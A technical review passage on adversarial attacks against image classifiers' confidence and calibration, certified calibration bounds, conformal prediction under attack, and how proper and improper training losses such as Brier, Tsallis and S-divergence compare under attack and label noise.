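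The conclusion depends on holding $\beta$ fixed while the forecast changes. If the attack instead shifts the logit margin by a fixed amount of 1, the same minimization gives a forecast of 0.957, which is more confident than the true probability. If the attack can shift the margin by half its size, the best forecast is 0.84. The last assumption is probably closer to real networks, where larger logits usually let the attacker cause larger shifts. Adversarial training can therefore lower confidence for the reason Ledda and colleagues give, but it won't necessarily do so.

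They then consider how much an attacker can change the entropy of a forecast. With two classes, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't change an image's label can't raise its entropy to the maximum. Overconfidence attacks lower the entropy instead, and they argue that these attacks can lower it more when the network's entropy is higher to begin with.

The first argument is weaker with more classes. A ten-class forecast of 0.30 for the predicted class and 0.078 for each of the others has an entropy of 2.15 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. An attacker can therefore make a network almost completely uncertain without changing its predicted label.

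### The measured range of uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench on 8,000 images from each dataset. They ran PGD for 150 steps, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class. The underconfidence attack pulls the predicted probabilities toward the uniform distribution by minimizing their cross-entropy with it. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus $1/K$, which stays large even when the network is very confident, so saturated softmax outputs shouldn't stall this attack as they can an ordinary cross-entropy attack.

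An image's uncertainty span is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks reach on it. On CIFAR-10, the average span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 across networks, excluding one whose design is known to mask gradients. On ImageNet, where the highest possible entropy is 6.9, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have smaller spans, but the relationship was weak. The network with the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-18 with only 52.48% robust accuracy.

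A small span is not necessarily good, because a network that always gives every class the same probability has a span of zero. The ResNet-18 was right on 85.71% of clean images, but its average confidence was about 39 percentage points lower than its accuracy.

Ledda and colleagues measure that gap with a signed version of ECE that is positive for underconfidence, although their printed formula has the opposite sign from their text and plots. Because the sum keeps each bin's sign, overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel, and the result is close to accuracy minus average confidence.

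Before any attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident, by 9 to 39 points. The overconfidence attack made only five networks overconfident on average, and none by more than 6 points. It brought confidence closer to accuracy for several of the others. On ImageNet, seven of the eight networks were underconfident before the attack, and four were overconfident after it, by 12 to 28 points.

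Ledda and colleagues also added 800 CIFAR-100 images from ten classes that the CIFAR-10 networks had never seen, and used the overconfidence attack to make them look familiar to the networks. To measure how well entropy separated the two groups, they computed the probability that a random unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a random familiar one. At 8/255, this probability fell from about 0.82 or 0.83 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the six networks. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

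### Less overconfident, but not better calibrated

The RobustBench study has no ordinary networks for comparison. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared each of 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with a network of the same architecture that they trained on clean images only. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions and found that it was consistently lower in the adversarially trained networks on clean, attacked and corrupted images.

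A separate measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows this chance for two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. "Squares" means AutoAttack's Square Attack.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
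| WRN-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

On clean images, the confidence of ordinary networks was slightly better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Under PGD, their wrong predictions usually had higher confidence than their right ones. Under Square Attack, their confidence still helped to tell the two apart. One likely reason is that Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, when the wrong class is barely ahead, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss.

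Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones on clean CIFAR-10 images. The first figure is hard to believe, because most of the ordinary networks were about 95% accurate, and if a network is overconfident in every bin, its usual ECE can't exceed its error rate. Their formula covers a family of measures that includes the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin, which might explain the figure.

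In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking on clean images. They ran four attacks that leave the label unchanged, on a PreActResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives ECE in percent, over bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (8/255), ordinary | CIFAR-10 (8/255), adversarial | ImageNet (2/255), ordinary | ImageNet (2/255), adversarial |
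|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true class | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the true class | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the predicted class | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |

The last row shows that the adversarially trained networks were underconfident, since an attack that raised their confidence improved their calibration. Adversarial training helped on ImageNet, where the highest ECE was 13.54% with it and 47.23% without it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated than the ordinary one in every row.

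The ordinary network's figures on CIFAR-10 are probably too low, though. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change the label of almost any image on such a network. The attacker can also move in a straight line toward the misclassified image and stop just before the label changes, where the top two classes are almost tied and confidence is at most about 0.5. Accuracy would stay at 95%, so a perfect attack could raise ECE to at least about 45%, but the strongest of the four attacks reached 18.79%.

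The evidence on whether adversarial training protects calibration under attack is also mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary recognition, and saw no significant gain. At a limit of 0.005, its log loss was 2.54, against 2.84 for the ordinary network. At 0.0005 the protection was proportionally larger, with a log loss of 1.21 against 1.42 and a Brier loss of 0.43 against 0.52.

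### Guaranteed limits on the Brier score and ECE

Certification proves a limit on the damage that any attack could do, whereas running an attack reveals only the damage that it finds. Emde and colleagues build on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. For each image, existing theory gives an $\ell_2$ radius within which the smoothed prediction cannot change, and lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ on its confidence.

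These limits directly give the certified Brier score. Emde and colleagues use the top-label version, the squared gap between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. Because the label can't change, the score is worst when the confidence is $l$ on every correct prediction and $u$ on every wrong one. Suppose nine correct predictions have confidence 0.80, with limits of 0.65 and 0.90, and one wrong prediction has confidence 0.60, with limits of 0.45 and 0.75. The score is 0.072 before the attack and at most 0.167 after it.

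The confidences that maximize the Brier score don't always maximize the ECE, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. For example, an attack might be able to move the confidence of a correct prediction between 0.62 and 0.72, and that of a wrong one between 0.58 and 0.68. The Brier score is highest at 0.62 and 0.68. With bins of width 0.1, both fall in the same bin, where average confidence is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.15. Moving the correct prediction to 0.71 puts it in its own bin and raises the ECE to 0.485, even though that prediction's error is smaller.

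Finding the highest ECE therefore means choosing a bin as well as a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as an optimization problem with binary variables and solve it approximately. Their method found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient-based search did. But an approximate search can miss the maximum, so its result, unlike the certified Brier score, is not a guarantee. Both measures cover only images whose label is certified at the given radius.

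On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certified Brier score roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25 for lightly smoothed networks but rose by less than half for heavily smoothed ones. The heavily smoothed networks were worse at small radii.

Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned smoothed CIFAR-10 networks on attacks that maximize either the Brier score or the calibration error, but still used cross-entropy to update the weights. The table compares networks trained with three attack objectives, showing the best-calibrated among those within 3 percentage points of the highest certified accuracy. Values are in percent.

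| Attack in training | Certified ECE, radius 0.05 | Certified ECE, radius 0.5 | Certified ECE, radius 1 | Certified Brier, radius 0.5 | Certified Brier, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10.90 | 49.30 | 56.36 | 28.88 | 36.25 |
| Brier score | 9.97 | 41.32 | 52.13 | 19.38 | 32.54 |
| Calibration error | 10.06 | 42.16 | 47.08 | 20.94 | 24.87 |

The gains are large at the two larger radii and small at 0.05. Some of the gain may come from selection, since each starting network had 16 fine-tuned versions per new attack. However, Emde and colleagues report that fine-tuning with the cross-entropy attack didn't achieve the same calibration. On ImageNet the gains are only 1% to 2%.

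### Prediction sets under attack

Split conformal prediction uses a classifier's probabilities to output a set of classes instead of a single class. It uses held-out labelled images to find a probability threshold that the true class passes about 90% of the time, and then includes every class above that threshold. The 90% rate holds for new images only if they resemble the held-out ones. If the threshold is 0.30 and an attack lowers the true class's probability from 0.35 to 0.25, the true class drops out of the set, even if it still has the highest probability.

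Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks on the held-out images as well as the test images. If both attacks have the same strength, the two groups resemble each other again and coverage returns to its target. A stronger attack on the held-out images lowers the threshold, which enlarges the prediction sets and raises coverage.

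The strength of a future attack is usually unknown, so Qian and Xing ask which test attack strengths keep coverage within a tolerance, such as 87% to 93%. In their approximation for small attacks, a stronger attack on the held-out images shifts this range of strengths upward but doesn't widen it. The range is wider for networks whose probabilities respond less to small changes in the input. Qian and Xing find that adversarial training produces smaller, more informative prediction sets. Their experiments use single-step FGSM, so a stronger attack method could reduce coverage further.

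### Comparing training losses

None of these experiments changes only the loss that updates the weights, so they don't show how training losses rank by probabilistic error under attack. Emde and colleagues changed the attack and kept cross-entropy for the weight updates. Ledda and colleagues tested networks trained with different losses, but the networks also differ in other ways. The table shows the signed calibration gap for four of their CIFAR-10 networks before and after each attack.

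| Network | Loss | Generated images | Uncertainty span | Gap, clean | Gap, underconfidence attack | Gap, overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | TRADES with squared error | 1 million | 0.470 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 50 million | 0.374 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 20 million | 0.380 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
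| Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Decoupled KL | 20 million | 0.347 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The squared-error network has the widest span but the smallest calibration gap in every column, so the two measures would rank these networks differently. Its smaller gap could come from the loss, its lower $\beta$ (3, against 5 for Wang and colleagues) or its smaller training set. The two WRN-28-10 networks are the most closely matched, and the one trained with decoupled KL was slightly more underconfident and had a slightly smaller span. Ledda and colleagues report neither log loss nor Brier loss. They also don't fit a temperature, and doing so could remove much of the calibration gap, since its sign is almost always the same.

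A fair comparison would also need more than one score, because adversarial training directly minimizes the worst-case value of the training loss. A network trained this way with cross-entropy should therefore have an advantage on worst-case log loss, and one trained with the Brier loss on worst-case Brier loss.

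## A 2026 comparison of proper scores on small datasets

Sarkar tested the effect of the training loss directly by training the same network on the same data with different losses, then evaluating the trained networks on both corrupted and attacked inputs. Using small datasets, Sarkar compared cross-entropy, the Brier loss, and two new strictly proper losses, and found that they performed almost equally well. However, the experiment was too small to detect modest differences, and Sarkar reports accuracy on altered inputs but not the quality of the probabilities.

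### Two scores with adjustable curvature

The class-aware quadratic score generalizes the Brier loss. For a forecast $p$ and a one-hot label $y$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,(y-p)^\top A\,(y-p)$$

where $A$ is a positive definite matrix, which makes the loss strictly proper. Setting $A$ to twice the identity matrix gives the Brier loss. Sarkar adds terms to $A$ that make it more costly to confuse classes with similar training examples and to make errors on rare classes.

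Suppose the first of three classes is correct and only the first two resemble each other. The forecasts (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) both have a Brier loss of 0.32. Adding a similarity term of strength 1 for the first two classes raises the losses to 0.64 and 0.40, so putting probability on the similar wrong class now gives the larger loss.

The other new loss starts from a convex function $F$ that adds "ridges" to a quadratic:

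$$F(p) = s\Bigl[\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert p-u\rVert^2 + \sum_r a_r\rho_r^2 \ln\cosh\Bigl(\frac{w_r\cdot p-b_r}{\rho_r}\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $u$ is the uniform forecast. $\ln\cosh(v)$ is close to $v^2/2$ near zero and close to a straight line further out. Each ridge therefore adds curvature only in a strip around the forecasts where $w_r \cdot p = b_r$, and $\rho_r$ sets the strip's width. A ridge placed where two classes have equal probability would make the loss more sensitive to errors when those classes are nearly tied.

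Both losses stay close to the Brier loss. If the curvature of $F$ always lies between $m$ and $M$, the excess loss lies between $m/2$ and $M/2$ times the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. Sarkar also rescales the two losses to the same average curvature, so large differences between them would have been surprising.

A third variant adds a penalty on small probability margins to the log-cosh loss and shrinks the penalty to zero during training. The combined loss isn't proper until the penalty reaches zero, and early stopping can select a network from before that point.

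### Why a bounded logit gradient doesn't bound sensitivity to the input

Sarkar's bound on the logit gradient follows from the formula $J(p)\,H(p)\,(p-y)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$ and $J$ is the Jacobian of the softmax. The length of $p-y$ is at most $\sqrt2$, which it reaches when the network puts all its probability on one wrong class. If the curvature of $F$ never exceeds $M$, then $H(p)(p-y)$ has length at most $M\sqrt2$.

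The softmax then shrinks the gradient. At temperature 1, for a vector $v$ of length 1, $v^\top J v$ equals the variance of the entry $v_k$ when one draws class $k$ with probability $p_k$. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the entries of $v$ can differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the variance is at most $1/2$. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ adds a factor of $1/T$. Together these give

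$$\lVert\nabla_z\ell\rVert \le M\sqrt2\cdot\frac{1}{2T} = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,T}$$

The log loss has unbounded curvature, so this argument gives no bound for it. But its logit gradient, $p-y$, has norm at most $\sqrt2$, the same bound as for the Brier loss at $T=1$. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect the Brier loss to be more robust than the log loss.

It also leaves out how fast the network's logits change with the input. For example, suppose two classifiers take a single input $x$, and their margins are $x$ and $100x$. The first at $x=5$ and the second at $x=0.05$ both have a margin of 5, the same probabilities and the same logit gradient. An attacker must move the input by 5 to flip the first prediction but only by 0.05 to flip the second.

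### The experiment

The main image dataset was Digits, which has 1,797 images. Sarkar trained a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers of 96 units. For each of five random seeds, Sarkar made a new split into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test images, so each test set had about 360 images. Every loss was trained with the same splits and batch order.

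Sarkar trained the networks on clean images and then altered the test images in four ways, with brightness on a 0 to 1 scale:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2
- salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels
- FGSM with a limit of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2
- PGD with a limit of 0.1 or 0.2

Sarkar plots the resulting accuracies and describes the differences between losses as small. On clean images, mean accuracy was 96.3% with cross-entropy and 96.7% with each of the three new losses. That gap is one or two images per test set and less than half the standard deviation across seeds.

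The added structure didn't help consistently either. On an artificial dataset with easily confused classes, versions of the class-aware score without the similarity or rare-class terms matched or beat the full version. On the unbalanced training data, where the new losses and cross-entropy did little better than guessing, a method that corrects for class frequencies reached a balanced accuracy of 62.9%. A model trained with a strictly proper loss learns the class frequencies in its training data whatever the loss's curvature, so changing the curvature doesn't replace correcting for them.

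### Calibration on clean digits

The table gives the average log loss and ECE on clean Digits images, before and after fitting a temperature on the validation images.

| Training loss | Log loss | ECE | Log loss, scaled | ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.136 | 0.038 | 0.124 | 0.021 |
| Brier | 0.148 | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.023 |
| Class-aware quadratic | 0.145 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.024 |
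| Log-cosh | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.022 |
| Log-cosh with margin penalty | 0.150 | 0.054 | 0.126 | 0.023 |

Cross-entropy had the best calibration before scaling, whereas square loss did better in the CIFAR experiments of Hu and colleagues. The networks trained with the new losses were probably underconfident. Their ECE was at least 0.050, more than overconfidence alone could produce at an error rate of about 3.3%. A loss that lowers confidence improves calibration only in networks that would otherwise be overconfident, as the results for focal loss also showed.

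Temperature scaling with a single temperature removed nearly all the differences. The gap between cross-entropy and the Brier loss fell from 0.017 to 0.002 in ECE and from 0.012 to 0.001 in log loss. Sarkar adds that the scaled figures may be slightly optimistic because the validation images were also used to decide when to stop training.

### What five seeds and two attacks can detect

Sarkar compares each loss with cross-entropy over five seeds using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and tests whether they tend to have the same sign. If two losses are equally good, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs are equally likely. Only two patterns give the most extreme result, in which all five differences have the same sign. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore $2/32 = 0.0625$, so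 even a loss that beat cross-entropy on all five seeds would not reach significance at the usual 0.05 level.

Six seeds would lower the minimum possible p-value to 0.031, but Sarkar corrects for multiple comparisons using Holm's method. With ten comparisons, this method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005, which takes at least nine seeds. Sarkar therefore treats the results as descriptive.

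The training set-up could also hide or create differences. All the main comparisons used one learning rate, although earlier studies found that squared error is sensitive to this choice. For every loss, Sarkar kept the network with the lowest log loss on validation images, which is a natural choice for cross-entropy but may not be the best for the other losses. Selecting networks this way also, in effect, stops training before the late growth in confidence that Guo and colleagues observed.

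Both attacks maximized cross-entropy on every network. Rounding probably didn't stop them, because these networks don't appear to be very confident. But Sarkar didn't run attacks on logit differences, query-based attacks or AutoAttack, so the measured accuracies may be too high by different amounts for different losses.

### The spherical score and the Tsallis family

Sarkar's comparison doesn't include the spherical score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) describes a family of strictly proper scores that extends it from squares to other powers. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares it with the log, Brier and two other proper scores as training rewards for language models that make forecasts. Nobody appears to have published AutoAttack or ImageNet-C results for image classifiers trained with the spherical score.

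The Tsallis score connects the log loss and the Brier loss. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give it as

$$(\gamma-1)\sum_k p_k^\gamma - \gamma\,p_c^{\gamma-1}$$

where $c$ is the true class and $\gamma > 1$. It is strictly proper. At $\gamma=2$ it equals the Brier loss minus 1, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it approaches the log loss, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Values in between react less sharply than the log loss to tiny probabilities. With the scale factor removed, the curvature at a probability of 0.01 is 100 for the log loss, 15 for $\gamma=1.5$ and 2 for the Brier loss.

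Dawid and Musio also discuss robustness, meaning that one outlier in the fitting data can shift the estimate only by a limited amount. They show that bounded curvature, which the Brier score has and the log score lacks, helps to guarantee this. Their result doesn't cover changes to an input after training.

A similar-looking loss is not proper. Da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, review the q-cross-entropy:

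$$\frac{1-p_c^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

This loss lacks the sum over all classes that makes the Tsallis score proper, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is proportional to the true probabilities raised to the power $1/q$. At $q=0.5$, for example, true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a forecast of 0.69 and 0.31. *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) describes the same distortion for its α-loss, which is this loss with $\alpha = 1/q$.

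Da Costa and Modenesi say the q-cross-entropy tolerates wrong labels because it limits the penalty for confident mistakes. It limits the penalty only when $q$ is below 1. At $q=2$ and a true-class probability of 0.01, the loss is 99, compared with 4.6 for the log loss.

### Why improper losses cope better with wrong labels

The distortion is useful when some labels are wrong. Suppose each image in a ten-class training set clearly belongs to one class, but 40% of the labels have been replaced at random with one of the other nine classes. An image has its correct label with probability 0.6, and a classifier trained with a strictly proper loss learns exactly that probability. *Being Properly Improper* (2021) makes the general point that training with a proper loss on distorted labels can produce distorted probabilities.

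| Loss | Strictly proper | Best forecast for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Log, Brier, spherical, Tsallis score | Yes | 0.60 |
| S-divergence, $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=-0.5$ | No | 0.87 |
| q-cross-entropy, $q=0.5$ | No | 0.95 |

Sarkar's results on Digits, with 40% of the training labels wrong and clean test labels, are consistent with this. Cross-entropy reached 91.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.391, and the class-aware score reached 92.1% with an ECE of 0.350. Networks trained with either loss were far too unsure of their mostly correct predictions. Generalized cross-entropy, a q-cross-entropy with $q$ below 1, reached 93.4% with an ECE of 0.027.

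The S-divergence losses in the table contain both families. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, define them, apart from a constant, as

$$\frac1A\Bigl[\sum_k p_k^{1+\beta} - \frac{1+\beta}{B}\,p_c^B\Bigr]$$

with $A = 1+\lambda(1-\beta)$ and $B = \beta-\lambda(1-\beta)$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the Tsallis score with $\gamma = 1+\beta$, and $\beta=1$ gives the Brier loss, each up to a constant and a scale factor. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the q-cross-entropy.

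The S-divergence loss is proper only if $\lambda=0$ or $\beta=1$. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that a forecast equal to the true probabilities $q_k$ is optimal only if $q_k^\beta - q_k^B$ is the same for every class. This holds for all possible probabilities only if $B=\beta$. Jana and Ghosh prove that the true probabilities minimize the S-divergence for every setting they allow, but their proof uses the true probabilities raised to the power $A$. Averaging the training loss over labels leaves them at the power 1, so the result applies to the training loss only when $A=1$.

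They recommend $\beta$ up to 0.1 and $\lambda$ between −1 and −0.5, which make the loss improper. Small positive $\beta$ and negative $\lambda$ also worked best in their tests with wrong labels on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### S-divergence losses on altered images

Most of the evidence for these losses concerns wrong labels, but two 2026 papers also tested them on attacked images. Jana and Ghosh altered MNIST images with FGSM and PGD at a limit of 0.3, using the gradients of a separate small network instead of those of the classifier being tested. They trained classifiers on these altered images and tested them on new images altered in the same way. The training images stayed fixed as the classifiers learned.

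Under PGD, the best S-divergence setting reached 99.58% accuracy on attacked images, about the same as cross-entropy. On clean images, cross-entropy scored only 65.2%, and the best S-divergence setting, the Brier loss, scored 65.8%. A classifier that does better on attacked images than on clean ones has probably learned to recognize the attack. The added pattern depends on the correct label, so it can reveal that label.

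Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, compared an S-divergence loss with eight others on small transformers. They attacked the networks directly, using FGSM on cross-entropy with perturbations of up to 8/255. On MNIST at 8/255, generalized cross-entropy did best and the S-divergence loss came second, with 80.6% accuracy. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, the S-divergence loss was the most accurate under attack. But its network reached only 73.3% on clean images, and always choosing the most common class would give 66.9% with or without an attack.

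The clean-image comparison also favours the S-divergence loss, because its scores on DermaMNIST and PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, are the highest test accuracies from 17 settings. On CIFAR-10 the loss reached 55.1%, compared with 60.6% for cross-entropy.

On PathMNIST, every classifier lost most of its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, whichever loss it was trained with. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that robust losses do not make a classifier robust to adversarial attacks without adversarial training. They acknowledge that PGD would have tested robustness more rigorously than FGSM, but a stronger attack could only have lowered the PathMNIST accuracies further.
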